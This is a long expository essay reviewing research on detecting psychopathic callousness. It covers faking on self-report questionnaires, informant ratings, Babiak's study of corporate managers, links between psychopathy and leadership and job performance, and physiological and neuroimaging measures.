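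Most of the improvements involved fearless dominance or coldheartedness, the PPI subscale that comes closest to measuring callousness. Unlike most of the other psychopathy scores, coldheartedness had small positive correlations with two of the three faking-good scales (.18 and .10). This might mean that some cold people were hiding how antisocial they were. Watts and colleagues prefer the explanation that faking-good scales partly measure emotional stability. Once the adjustment removes stability from a trait like boldness, the remainder resembles antisocial behavior more closely. They found similar improvements when they adjusted for ordinary personality traits such as warmth, which supports their view.

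These studies are fairly good evidence that psychopathic people don't ruin psychopathy questionnaires when they have nothing to gain by it. Scott Lilienfeld, who helped create the PPI, was an author of both the Ray and the Watts papers, but the results with the LSRP were similar. The more serious limitation is that participants usually had a promise of confidentiality and no reason to lie, and a correction for faking can't improve much if hardly anyone is faking. Everyone in the Watts sample had also been in trouble with the law, and Watts and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to successful psychopaths.

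### Faking on request

In *Self-Report Measures of Psychopathy*, Kelsey, Rogers and Robinson (2015) asked jail detainees with moderate or high levels of psychopathy to make a good impression on three questionnaires: the LSRP, the PPI-R and the SRP-4, which follows the structure of Hare's checklist. On average, the detainees scored as less psychopathic than college students and ordinary members of the community.

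The more psychopathic detainees generally lowered their scores further, but this may be because they started with higher scores, not because they were better at faking. If two men who are equally good at faking both end up near the bottom of the scale, the one who started higher will show the larger drop. Either way, their scores no longer show which man is more psychopathic.

Kelsey and colleagues tried to identify faked answers with the PPI-R's virtue scale and an index they adapted for the SRP-4, but they still concluded that all these questionnaires are highly vulnerable to faking. John Edens's team had found a similar problem in a 2001 experiment in which students filled in the original PPI both normally and while trying to look good. The students claimed more unlikely virtues when they were faking, but when the researchers used the scale measuring those claims to separate faked questionnaires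 from honest ones, they misclassified many.

The detainees were following instructions, so the experiment shows what they could do, but not how many would do it to get a job or parole. Most would presumably try, since the right answers are obvious and the reward is large. Statistical correction would then help little. It can help if people distort their answers by different amounts and the validity scale measures those amounts well. But if everyone gives the best possible answers, the data contain no differences between callous and kind people for a correction to recover.

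### Asking people who know him

Another way to check a questionnaire is to have someone who knows the person, called an informant, fill it out about them. Ray and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Joshua Miller's team did this with 64 adults from the community. The typical correlation between self-ratings and informants' ratings was .64, and there was only modest evidence that people rated themselves as less psychopathic than their informants did. Miller's team suggested that psychopathic people know what they are like but don't mind, and that observers mistake this indifference for a lack of insight.

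Agreement between self-reports and informant ratings depends a good deal on who the informant is. *Evaluating the validity of brief prototype-based informant ratings of triarchic psychopathy traits* (Lowman, Patrick and colleagues, 2021) compared the self-descriptions of 322 Italian prisoners with ratings by their case managers. Each case manager read short descriptions of boldness, meanness and disinhibition and rated from 1 to 7 how well each fit the prisoner. Lowman and colleagues compared their results with those of two earlier studies, one of college roommates and one of patients in a forensic psychiatric hospital, rated by staff.

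| Agreement between self-description and informant | Boldness | Meanness | Disinhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| College roommates | .52 | .54 | .36 |
| Forensic patients and staff | .45 | .23 | .34 |
| Prisoners and case managers | .26 | .18 | .30 |

The case managers gave only one rating per trait, while the other informants answered many items, which probably explains some of the low figures in the last row. But in both institutions staff and inmates agreed least about meanness, whereas roommates agreed about it as much as they did about boldness. A roommate sees how someone behaves when a friend is ill or it is his turn to clean the kitchen, while a case manager may only see whether a prisoner is arrogant or breaks rules. The case managers' ratings of meanness and disinhibition correlated at .65, so they tended to see the same men as both cruel and impulsive, and would probably overlook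 a callous man who kept to the rules.

By contrast, when two prisoners had equal ratings for meanness and disinhibition, case managers viewed the bolder one more favorably. They thought he behaved better, had stronger ties outside prison and would do better after release. Yet the prisoners they rated as bolder were serving somewhat longer sentences. Lowman and colleagues see this as an example of Cleckley's mask. It may also be a halo effect, since each prisoner's ratings all came from the same case manager, who may have formed a generally good opinion of a confident man.

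When a man and his informant disagree, it is often unclear which of them to believe. Lowman and colleagues describe a study of couples with a history of violence by the man. The men's own psychopathy scores predicted the violence they admitted to but not the violence their partners reported, while the partners' ratings of the men predicted only the violence the partners reported.

Disagreement also seems to grow as psychopathic traits become more severe. Lowman and colleagues cite a study in which women in prison who were more callous and emotionally shallow disagreed more with their informants. In the roommate study, too, the gap was wider for students with higher psychopathy scores. The strong agreement in community samples may therefore come mostly from people who have little to hide.

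Letting someone choose his own informants adds another bias. A man who has cheated three friends will name a fourth who still likes him, and the three who know him best will never fill in the form. The fourth friend may also have learned about the man's past from the man himself, so the friend's ratings partly repeat the self-description they are supposed to check. Either problem can make the two accounts agree closely when both are wrong. The Italian prisoners did not choose their case managers, which removes this bias, but a case manager may know a prisoner only slightly. The most useful informant is someone the assessor picks who has depended on the person for a long time, such as a former flatmate or business partner.

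### What a low score means

A low psychopathy score is some evidence that a person isn't psychopathic if they had no reason to lie. As an invented example, suppose that 10 of 1,000 adults are psychopathic, and that an anonymous questionnaire gives high scores to 7 of them and to 10% of everyone else. Only 3 of the 894 people with low scores would be psychopathic, or about 0.3%, compared with 1% of the whole group.

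Now suppose the same 1,000 people are applying for a job and most of the callous ones fake their answers. Only 1 of the 10 psychopathic applicants gets a high score, as do 5% of the others. Of the roughly 950 applicants with low scores, 9 would be psychopathic, which is still about 1%. The employer would learn almost nothing from a low score.

A validity scale helps a little with individual applicants. If someone has a low psychopathy score but claims many unlikely virtues, the employer should ignore the low score. She should not take these claims as proof that he is callous, because kind people also exaggerate when they want a job, and conscientious people tend to score higher on these scales even when they answer honestly. If he claims only a normal number of virtues, his low score deserves slightly more weight, although he may still be lying carefully.

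A high callousness score is stronger evidence than a low one, because few applicants would pretend to be callous. The employer should first check that the applicant read the questions, for example by looking for contradictory answers. If he did read them, he either failed to notice how his answers look or doesn't care, and she can ask him about them. A low score gives her nothing similar to ask about, because it mainly shows that the applicant could tell which answers she wanted, as both kind and callous applicants can.

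## Reading what colleagues report and what companies reward

Many companies ask a manager's boss, peers and subordinates to rate him, a practice called 360-degree feedback. These people have seen him on ordinary days as well as in interviews. In the best-known study of psychopathy in business, colleagues noticed that something was wrong, but their companies seemed to ignore it. That study has serious weaknesses, and people often cite it for claims that aren't in it.

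### Seven companies and 203 managers

Paul Babiak, an industrial psychologist, advised seven companies in the United States on developing their managers. In *Corporate Psychopathy*, Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010) analyzed the information he gathered on 203 people the companies had chosen for management training. The group included 21 chief executives or presidents, 51 vice presidents, 41 directors and 45 professionals who did not manage anyone.

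Babiak interviewed each person, watched them in meetings and talked to their colleagues, in some cases over two years. He also read their personnel files, which contained references and background checks. He then scored everyone on the PCL-R, leaving out two items about criminal history that did not apply and scaling up the rest.

The average score was 3.6 out of 40, compared with about 22 among male offenders, and four fifths of the group scored 3 or less. But eight people, or 3.9%, reached the usual cutoff of 30, and one of them scored 34. When Babiak and colleagues converted the scores to a shorter version of the checklist, 5.9% of the group reached a level that suggests possible psychopathy, compared with 1.2% of a large community sample.

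The companies separately provided their own assessments. Most participants had anonymous ratings from five to ten colleagues on several skills, and most had a recent performance appraisal, usually by their immediate boss. The companies had secretly listed about 42% of the group as "high potentials," people they expected to rise much further.

| Company's assessment | Correlation with PCL-R score |
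|---|---|
| Communication skills | .33 |
| Strategic thinking | .30 |
| Creativity | .27 |
| Leadership skills | .04 |
| Performance appraisal | −.41 |
| Management style | −.49 |
| Being a team player | −.71 |
| Rank in the company | .02 |
| High-potential status | no significant link |

People who were more psychopathic gave better presentations but were worse at working with others, and their bosses thought they did their jobs worse. Yet they were about as senior as everyone else and about as likely to be listed as high-potential employees.

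### Noticing a problem and acting on it

People had noticed problems with the psychopathic managers and rated them poorly. Those ratings were in the companies' own files, so the companies had reason to hold the managers back. While Babiak was collecting data, the companies fired two people from the sample for poor performance, neither of whom had a high PCL-R score. They put two high scorers on probation, one for conflict with his boss and the other for poor technical work. Both responded with legal action.

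An employer who doesn't know about an employee's callousness needs better ways of detecting it, but one who knows and promotes the person anyway needs different rules for promotion. That employer would probably ignore the results of another personality test too.

The colleagues had not necessarily noticed callousness. The team-player rating covered sharing information and credit, keeping others informed and working toward agreement. A disorganized manager might do badly on it while caring a great deal about his staff. The companies had no diagnosis and could delay a promotion without one.

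The eight highest scorers were also relatively easy to notice. Since nobody can reach 30 on the PCL-R through charm and callousness alone, all eight must also have been impulsive, irresponsible or antisocial. A callous manager who was careful and reliable would have scored far lower, so the study cannot show whether his colleagues would have noticed him.

When Babiak and colleagues analyzed the four groups of items together, only the interpersonal group, which covers charm, grandiosity, lying and manipulation, independently predicted bad ratings for teamwork, management and performance. The items on lack of remorse and empathy did not improve the prediction. The four groups overlapped too much for this result to be conclusive, but it gives no reason to think colleagues were detecting callousness itself.

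### How far to trust the scores

Only Babiak scored the participants, though he discussed some cases with Hare and another psychologist. Earlier evidence showed that professionals who assess the same person often disagree. The 3.9% came from eight people out of 203, so lower scores for four of them would have halved it. Even if every score was right, a count that small means the true share among similar managers could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%.

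The pattern of scores is also a little suspicious. Only one person scored between 25 and 29, although psychopathic traits usually vary by degree, and the average correlation between items was .59, which is very high. A rater who formed a generally good or bad opinion of each person would produce the same close agreement between items that Babiak and colleagues present as a sign of reliability.

The correlation of −.71 with teamwork is probably inflated for another reason. Babiak based his scores partly on conversations with participants' bosses, peers and subordinates. The company ratings came from the same kinds of people, and perhaps often from the same individuals. A subordinate who told Babiak that her manager was a selfish liar may also have rated the manager low on teamwork, in which case her opinion affected both scores.

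Participants usually chose the colleagues who rated them, which should have made the ratings more favorable. This makes the low marks for teamwork more striking and the high marks for communication less so.

The companies' choice of participants may have exaggerated the contrast between presentation and performance. Suppose that half of a company's 1,000 managers present themselves well and half do their jobs well, and that the two abilities are unrelated. The company invites everyone with at least one of these abilities to its training program. Only half of the 500 good presenters it invites do their jobs well, compared with all of the 250 poor presenters. Anyone who studied only the people in the program would wrongly conclude that good presenters tend to be worse at their jobs than poor presenters.

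The choice of participants also limits what the study can show about companies' failure to act. If a company had fired a psychopathic manager or stopped promoting him because of his bad reviews, he would probably never have entered the program, so we can't tell from Babiak's sample how often companies did this.

### From eight managers to one in five chief executives

The idea of the psychopathic executive became popular before there was much evidence for it. In 2002, after a talk to Canadian police officers, Hare answered a journalist's question by saying that not all psychopaths are in prison and that some are in the boardroom. Newspapers around the world repeated the remark.

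*A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) cites Babiak and Hare's popular book *Snakes in Suits* (2006) for the claim that 3.5% of "top executives" have very high psychopathy scores. The figure is very close to the 3.9% in the 2010 paper, so it probably comes from the same consulting work. But most people in the 2010 sample were not top executives. The paper gives the positions of seven of the nine people who scored 25 or more, and none of them was a chief executive. Two were vice presidents and two were directors, about as many as one would expect if psychopathy were unrelated to rank.

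Later summaries overstated the finding. In *Workplace psychopathy*, Fradera (2013) warns that the common figure of 3% for managers depends on a single study, but then wrongly says that high scorers in Babiak's sample tended to hold higher positions. The original paper encourages this reading by ending with the prediction that "sour cream will continue to rise to the top," although the correlation between scores and rank was .02. Babiak and Hare were also developing a questionnaire for businesses to screen for psychopathic traits, and the paper recommends such instruments.

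By 2018, headlines were claiming that one in five chief executives is a psychopath (Iowa State University, 2018). That number seems to come from a questionnaire study in which 21% of participants, all people working in supply-chain management, had high scores. The 21% figure is also the highest in Sanz-García and colleagues' review of prevalence studies.

Nobody has measured psychopathy in a representative sample of chief executives. Psychopathy may well be more common among managers than in the general population, but the leadership studies described below suggest that the difference is small.

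### Becoming a leader and leading well

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) pooled 92 samples to test how psychopathic traits relate to leadership. The traits had a weak positive correlation with becoming a leader, a weak negative correlation with being an effective one, and a moderate negative correlation with transformational leadership, which means inspiring and developing one's staff.

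Psychologists usually call a correlation of around .1 weak. Suppose that 1% of a large company's employees are psychopathic, that one employee in ten is a leader, and that psychopathic traits correlate .1 with becoming a leader. If the traits and the tendency to become a leader both follow a bell curve, about 1.5% of the leaders would be psychopathic. The correlation would have to be about .4 to produce the 4% that people quote from Babiak's sample.

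Among men, psychopathic traits were weakly and positively related to both becoming a leader and being effective. Among women, they were largely unrelated to becoming a leader and negatively related to being effective. Harms told Iowa State that men "are getting away with it." That may be right, but the studies measured effectiveness with ratings by supervisors, peers and subordinates, along with some self-ratings. Raters who admire toughness in men but dislike it in women would score the same behavior differently. The behavior might also differ, and ratings alone can't show which explanation is correct. A callous man may get better ratings than an equally callous woman, which is a problem for anyone using ratings to detect callousness.

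Landay and colleagues also found small curved relationships. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms suggest that a moderate level of psychopathic traits might be best for a leader, because very timid people struggle to make hard decisions. The advantage would come from boldness, which is almost unrelated to caring about others. *Psychopathy and leadership effectiveness*, the study of leaders and their subordinates described earlier, found little sign that moderate levels are best.

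### Psychopathy and job performance

Psychopathic traits seem to make people somewhat worse at their jobs, but estimates of how much vary. O'Boyle and colleagues pooled six decades of research on psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. Psychopathy correlated −.10 with job performance in 68 samples and .07 with counterproductive behavior, such as theft, sabotage and bullying, in 27 samples. A correlation of −.10 means that about 47% of the more psychopathic half of employees would be in the better-performing half, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. An employer could not learn much about one employee's character from a difference that small.

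These studies probably understated the effect, for several reasons. Employees described their own psychopathic traits, and many of them were police officers or applicants, who had good reason to look well adjusted. The most common measure was an old clinical scale with many questions about family conflict and trouble with authority but fewer about callousness. The employees' scores on it varied only about three quarters as much as the reference group's, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation smaller.

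Roth and Klehe (2025), in *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks*, pooled 166 newer samples totaling 49,350 people. They concluded that psychopathy "substantially" reduces job performance and voluntary helping, and increases counterproductive behavior. They contrast this with the weak effects that O'Boyle and colleagues found. Newer psychopathy questionnaires may explain part of the difference. But some of the larger effect could be artificial wherever employees reported both their traits and their misconduct, because people who admit to one are more likely to admit to the other. Hedrih (2026), in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*, also points out that the data show only correlations, so the claim that psychopathy "reduces" performance is too strong.

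The effects came mainly from secondary psychopathy, which involves impulsiveness, hostility and unstable emotions. Primary psychopathy, the cold and manipulative kind, had weaker effects. A bad work record is therefore better evidence that someone is impulsive than that he is callous, and a good one is only weak evidence that he cares about his colleagues.

Authority may make callousness harder to detect. O'Boyle and colleagues found that psychopathy was less strongly linked to counterproductive behavior in jobs that gave people authority. One explanation is that only people who can control themselves get such jobs. Another is that authority gives people ways to do harm that the usual questionnaires don't cover. O'Boyle and colleagues give the example of a police officer who steals nothing but provokes suspects so that he can use force. So many of the samples of people in authority came from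 police forces and prisons that the result may not apply to business managers.

### Harm to staff and investors

The management researcher Clive Boddy has made some of the strongest claims about the harm "corporate psychopaths" do to staff. In a 2011 study, he asked Australian office workers to rate managers on a list of psychopathic traits and to say how often they saw people mistreated at work. He concluded that the 1% of employees who were psychopathic accounted for about 26% of the bullying.

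But the same workers supplied both the ratings and the reports of bullying. Someone who watches a manager humiliate people will call him callous, so the two answers are bound to agree. A worker who dislikes his manager for some other reason may exaggerate both. Boddy's figure may be good evidence that a few managers do much of the bullying, but it doesn't show that those managers would score as psychopathic if someone else assessed them. Similar doubts apply to *When it's not safe to be me*, which links employees' well-being to how psychopathic they think their manager is.

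*No Regard for Those Who Need It* avoids this problem. Leaders answered a psychopathy questionnaire about themselves, and their subordinates separately rated how much the leaders put their own interests first. The correlation was .24, so about 58% of the leaders in the more psychopathic half would also be in the more self-serving half. Subordinates do seem to notice a psychopathic boss's selfishness, though less reliably than Boddy's results suggest.

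The harm may depend on how much power the leader has. PsyPost's *Teams led by powerful but psychopathic leaders perform worse, study finds* (2023) describes a study of middle managers in Germany, in which Iris Kranefeld examined whether power changes the effect of meanness, the callous component of the triarchic model. The result is a more direct warning about promotion than most of the research, because meanness is closer to callousness than a total psychopathy score.

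The effect on a company's profits is less clear. Harms told Medical Xpress (2018) that psychopathic leaders neither help nor hurt the bottom line, although "their subordinates will still hate them." However, his study relied on ratings, and a manager's ratings are a poor measure of company profits.

In a study published in 2018, Leanne ten Brinke, who analyzed the prison clips described earlier, and two colleagues coded the nonverbal behavior of 101 hedge fund managers in recorded interviews to estimate their psychopathic tendencies. They then compared these estimates with the funds' returns from 2005 to 2015. Managers with stronger psychopathic tendencies had annual returns just under one percentage point lower. Over ten years, a million dollars grows to about $1.97 million at 7% a year, but to only $1.79 million at 6%.

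The study's weak point is its measure of psychopathy. Even forty students together could only roughly judge psychopathy in prisoners from short clips, so some of these managers may have seemed psychopathic without being so. Such random errors would usually make a real link look smaller. But the coders might also have picked up another trait, such as overconfidence, that makes people invest badly. The study is fair evidence against hiring a fund manager because he seems ruthless, but weaker evidence about how callousness itself affects returns.

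Large frauds are the cases most likely to make people think of psychopathy. Günter Stahl and two colleagues applied the PCL-R to six chief executives involved in famous corporate scandals, including Jeffrey Skilling of Enron and Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom. WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite* reports that all six scored above the population average but below the threshold for psychopathy. The team also found Machiavellian tendencies in all six and strong narcissism in two.

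These scores don't show that the six men cared about the people they harmed. The researchers found no sign of serious misconduct in their childhood or adolescence, and without it the PCL-R threshold is very hard to reach, however callous a person is. The study also had no comparison group of honest chief executives, many of whom might score about as high. It does show that someone can preside over an enormous fraud without meeting the usual definition of a psychopath. The six companies also had weak internal controls, badly designed incentives and strong pressure on senior managers to conform, which may explain as much of the fraud as the men's personalities do.

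### How a known problem gets promoted

In Babiak's results, psychopathic managers tended to get bad appraisals, which their immediate boss usually wrote. This doesn't quite fit the picture of a manager who charms his boss and bullies his staff. If charm helped these managers, it probably worked on more senior executives, who decided which people had potential but may have seen them mostly at meetings and presentations.

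Babiak and colleagues think these executives relied on instinct. They could mistake grandiosity for confidence, lack of remorse for toughness, and unrealistic goals for vision. Once they believed someone was a future leader, bad reviews did not change their minds. This account is plausible and draws on Babiak's long experience as a consultant, but the study did not record how the executives made any particular promotion decision. They may also have known what these managers were like and wanted someone ruthless.

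Short tenures make it easier for managers to move on before the harm they cause becomes visible. A manager might take over a department, cut its training budget and push the staff hard. Profits rise in the first year, he presents the figures well, and after 18 months he gets a bigger job. His best employees resign the following year, and his successor gets the blame. Each annual appraisal could be accurate for its own year and still fail to show the harm he caused.

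Staff may also need time to work out what their manager is like. In *No Regard for Those Who Need It*, subordinates who had worked with a leader longer rated him as slightly more self-serving (a correlation of .19), but those who saw him more often rated him as slightly less so (−.18). PsyPost's *Psychopathic leaders use surface acting to gain trust* describes research in which leaders with primary psychopathic traits kept their followers' trust by displaying emotions they did not feel. Such acting may delay the discovery, though the study didn't test whether it works for long.

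According to Iowa State University, victims of an abusive manager tend to look for another job instead of reporting him, so his file shows no complaints and his remaining staff are the ones who can tolerate him. Companies may also avoid confronting a manager who might sue, as both of Babiak's high scorers who were on probation did. A new employer usually doesn't see his old ratings and has to judge him by an interview, where good communication skills help most.

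Landay recommends talking to a manager's peers, subordinates and supervisors before promoting him, instead of relying on quarterly results. This would help companies that don't already collect such feedback, but the companies in Babiak's study did. They might have gained more by choosing the raters themselves, asking people who had left the manager's team, and counting resignations for a year or two after he moved on. Companies could also require promotion committees to explain in writing why they were overruling bad ratings.

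These checks would mostly catch managers who treat people badly in ways that others can see, and many of those managers would not be psychopathic. That is acceptable for deciding promotions, since a company has good reason not to promote any of them. But a callous manager who treats his staff well because it helps his career would pass every check.

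## Looking for callousness in the body and brain

A callous manager can choose how to treat his staff, but he has much less control over how much his palms sweat or how hard he blinks at a loud noise. If callous people's bodies react differently, a test of those reactions might detect callousness in someone whose conduct is faultless. Psychologists have looked for such differences since the 1950s, mostly in prisoners. The differences they have found are small, and at least one of the reactions is easier to control than it first appeared.

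### Sweat, blinks and fear

Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, so electrodes on a person's hand can detect a rise in arousal within seconds. In the classic test, most people start to sweat when a signal warns them that an electric shock may follow. Kozhuharova, Dickson and colleagues (2019), in *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy*, trace this work to the psychologist David Lykken, who found that psychopathic people's skin reacted less. Several later studies found the same in offenders waiting for a shock.

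A shock threatens the person himself, so a weak reaction to it doesn't necessarily mean he is indifferent to others. Showing him someone else's distress tests callousness more directly. In 1997 James Blair's team did this with 18 psychopathic inmates and 18 others. The psychopathic men's skin reacted less than the others' to pictures of people in distress, but about as much to threatening pictures. One would expect this pattern if the test detects callousness, though groups of 18 give only a rough estimate.

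The startle test uses a sudden burst of noise to make people blink, and an electrode below the eye measures how strongly the muscle contracts. People usually blink harder when they are looking at something unpleasant, because they are already on guard. Researchers play the noise at unpredictable moments during a series of pictures. Because some people blink strongly at everything, researchers subtract each person's average blink strength during neutral pictures from the average during unpleasant ones. This difference tends to be smaller in psychopathic people.

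Kozhuharova and colleagues pooled 12 studies of reactions to threat in 1,112 male offenders. Six studies measured startle, four measured brain waves, one measured heart rate and only one, with 14 men, measured skin conductance. Men with more of the interpersonal and affective traits of psychopathy, such as manipulation and callousness, reacted less (a correlation of −.22). Reactions were unrelated to impulsive and antisocial traits (−.005) and barely related to total PCL-R scores (−.05).

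A correlation of −.22 means that about 57% of the men in the more callous and manipulative half would also be in the less reactive half. That figure may be slightly too high because, for seven of the studies, Kozhuharova and colleagues had to calculate the correlation from statistical models that included other predictors. They note that adjusting for antisocial traits strengthens the link.

A weak startle is also an ambiguous sign of callousness. *The startle reflex as an indicator of psychopathic personality* (2021) reviewed 40 studies and linked weak startle to both boldness and meanness. A kind firefighter with steady nerves might therefore produce the same weak blink as a callous fraudster.

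The evidence from people outside prison is mixed. Buckels, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy*, found that unpleasant pictures strengthened the startle blink less in ordinary people who described themselves as callous. Pupil widening is another involuntary reaction. According to *A reduction in the pupil's response to affective sounds in psychopathy*, pupils widened less at emotional pictures in two groups of forensic patients or offenders with psychopathic traits, but a study of people in the community found no such effect.

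The broadest review of heart rate and skin conductance, *Heart rate and skin conductance associations with physical aggression* (2022), covers 101 studies and 769 results. It describes the results as "heterogeneous and bidirectional," meaning that antisocial people reacted more than others in some studies and less in others. The differences were largest for psychopathy and for the most violent offenders, and they depended on the task and the method of analysis. An examiner who measured one applicant with one task would have trouble knowing whether a strong or a weak reaction suggested callousness.

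Tests that score people's answers instead of their bodily reactions have done no better. In *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types*, Eisenbarth, Carrington and colleagues (2025) pooled eight studies that used tasks such as naming emotions, and found no association between people's scores and psychopathy.

### Can psychopathic people beat a lie detector?

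The polygraph records sweating, breathing and blood flow during questioning. The examiner usually compares a suspect's reactions to questions about the crime with his reactions to other uncomfortable questions, such as whether he has ever betrayed a friend, and treats a stronger reaction to the crime questions as a sign of lying. Psychopathic people sweat less while waiting for a shock, so one might expect them to pass easily.

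David Raskin and Robert Hare tested whether psychopaths could beat a polygraph in a 1978 study of 48 prisoners, half of them psychopathic. Half of each group took $20 in a staged theft. An examiner who did not know which men had taken the money judged 88% of them correctly and 4% wrongly, and could not decide about the rest. The psychopathic men were as easy to catch as the others. Christopher Patrick and William Iacono also found no advantage for psychopathic prisoners in 1989, when the men had more to lose by failing, although many innocent men failed the test too.

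This may be because the test compares reactions between questions, and a man who reacts weakly to everything can still react more strongly to one question than to another. Staged thefts are very different from a murder investigation, so these experiments leave some doubt, but they don't support the popular idea that psychopaths can beat the polygraph.

The polygraph is still the wrong instrument for detecting callousness. It is meant to show whether someone is lying about a particular act, and kind and callous people alike may be guilty or innocent of that act. Asking Cleckley's imitator whether he cares about others would not expose him, because he believes that he does.

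### Watching the brain respond to someone else's pain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. In a typical empathy study, a person in the scanner sees a hand getting hurt, then a similar unharmed hand. The researchers look for brain areas that are more active during the painful scene. Some of these areas also respond when the person is hurt himself, and researchers often interpret weak activity there as a sign that other people's pain does not move him.

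Seara-Cardoso, Viding and colleagues (2015), in *Neural responses to others’ pain vary with psychopathic traits*, scanned healthy men in this way. According to *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits*, men with more interpersonal and affective traits had weaker responses in several of these areas, but those with more antisocial traits had stronger ones. A man with many traits of both kinds might therefore have a normal scan.

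In 2013, Harma Meffert's team ran the most important experiment for detecting callousness. They scanned the brains of roughly 50 people, some of them psychopathic offenders. The participants watched clips of hands, including a hand being hurt, first with no particular instructions and then while trying to feel what the person in the clip was feeling. The researchers also did what the clips had shown to the participants' own hands, to see which brain areas responded to the real experience.

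The psychopathic offenders' brains responded less to the clips than other people's did when no instructions were given. Their responses grew when the researchers told them to empathize. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes these stronger responses as similar to those of the controls, while *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* reports only that the difference between the groups shrank. The second description is safer because a study this small can easily miss a moderate difference.

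More generally, *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* argues that most experiments on emotion and psychopathy don't show that psychopathic people are unable to respond normally, because participants just watch or listen. Psychopathic people may respond abnormally in these experiments because they pay less attention to other people's feelings or have less interest in responding to them.

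Not every experiment has had the same result. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, asked 121 prisoners to imagine a painful accident happening to themselves or to somebody else. When the 37 men with PCL-R scores of 30 or more imagined themselves in pain, the usual brain areas became active. When they imagined another person in pain, those areas did not become active, and activity rose in the ventral striatum, which responds to rewards. The men may have enjoyed the thought, but the ventral striatum also responds to things that merely catch a person's attention. The experiment compared only these two instructions, so the men might have responded even less without any.

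Meffert's result fits the man with dormant concern better than it fits Cleckley's imitator, who should not gain a feeling he lacks just because someone asks for it. But activity in these areas can also reflect attention, or an effort to work out what the other person feels, so the scans don't prove that the offenders were moved.

The result is a problem for any detector that assumes psychopathic people have a fixed deficit. It would treat weak brain activity as callousness and normal activity as concern. A man who wants parole will know why he is in the scanner. He can try hard to empathize for half an hour, produce a normal scan, and then go back to not noticing other people. Because his response would be genuine during the scan, a check for faking would find nothing wrong.

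An examiner could scan a prisoner with and without the instruction to empathize and treat a large difference as the warning sign. This would work only if the prisoner did not empathize on his own during the scan without the instruction, and he has good reason to. Presenting that scan as a memory test might help until prisoners learned its real purpose.

### How consistent are the brain findings?

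Several theories predict that psychopathic people have an underactive amygdala, a brain structure involved in fear and other emotions. Deming and Koenigs (2020), in *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy*, pooled 25 fMRI studies and found the amygdala more active in psychopathic people. An earlier meta-analysis had found it less active, and *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths* reports the same. Deming and Koenigs could not replicate any of the earlier meta-analysis's findings, though they selected and combined studies differently.

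Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, reviewed 101 studies of the inner surface of the frontal lobes, another region that theories often mention. Of 1,573 statistical tests, 85% found no relationship with psychopathy, and the significant results were scattered across the region. The original papers placed 14 spots where psychopathic people had less activity in one part of the region, but only four of those spots were mainly inside that part. The evidence from empathy tasks was somewhat stronger, with three of eight studies finding less activity there in people with higher total psychopathy scores.

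Some of the null results may come from studies too small to detect a real difference. The studies of activity in that part of the frontal lobes had 63 participants on average, and the smallest third averaged only 22. In the smallest third, 94% of tests found no significant difference, compared with 82% in the largest third. Significant results were also more common than the roughly 5% expected by chance, although journals' preference for positive findings could explain some of the excess.

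Review articles have underreported these null results. *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* (Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues, 2021) compared original studies of brain structure with the reviews that summarized them. Of 791 results in 38 original studies, 64% were null, compared with only 9% of the 1,001 results mentioned in 45 reviews. Reviews that recommended practical uses, such as judging whether an offender is responsible for a crime, were no more accurate than the rest. *Psychopathy* (2021), a book chapter on "neurohype," found that writing for the courts also neglected null results about the amygdala. Three researchers worked on both the 2021 comparison and the 2024 review of the frontal lobes, so these critiques are not fully independent, but both rest on published results that anyone can count again.

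Studies of a single kind of task can look more consistent. *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role* found that six of seven fMRI studies of emotional faces reported weaker activity in psychopathic people. But that count includes weaker activity anywhere in the brain, and a test for callousness would have to specify the area in advance. In one of the studies, the areas differed depending on whether the face was happy, fearful, sad or in pain.

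Larger samples have not settled the matter. In *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, Radecki, Maurer and colleagues (2026) found that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, had a larger surface area in psychopathic men. They had expected less brain tissue, as a meta-analysis of smaller studies had found. When they trained a statistical model on some of the men and tested it on the others, surface area explained about 8% of the variation in interpersonal and affective scores, a correlation of about .28. Surface area did not predict how empathetic the men said they were.

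Nearly all the studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist took place in prisons or forensic hospitals, and studies done elsewhere can find the opposite. Lasko, Chester and colleagues (2019) scanned 64 students for *An investigation of the relationship between psychopathy and greater gray matter density*. Those who described themselves as more callous and manipulative had denser gray matter in a left frontal area that helps with self-control (a correlation of .30 after adjusting for impulsiveness). Among 80 people in steady relationships, the correlations were .15 and .17, small enough to be due to chance. These results are weak, but they concern the kind of person a prison study misses. If callous people who stay out of trouble have more tissue in such areas, checking brain scans for deficits will not identify them.

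### From a group difference to one person

A reliable difference between groups may be little help in judging one person. Suppose psychopathic people react less than others on average, and both groups' reactions follow bell curves with the same spread. The table shows how well a test would separate the two groups for different gaps between their averages. The last column assumes a cutoff that wrongly flags 5% of people who aren't psychopathic.

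| Gap between the averages, in standard deviations | Chance that a random psychopathic person reacts less than a random other person | Share of psychopathic people the test flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 61% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 13% |
| 1.0 | 76% | 26% |

The first row is the most realistic. If the correlation of −.22 for threat reactions holds throughout a prison, the 15% of men with the most interpersonal and affective traits would react about 0.4 standard deviations less than the rest. In a prison with 1,000 men, the test would flag about 16 of those 150 and miss the other 134. It would also flag about 43 of the remaining 850. Roughly 27% of the flagged men would be in the high-trait group, compared with 15% of men picked at random.

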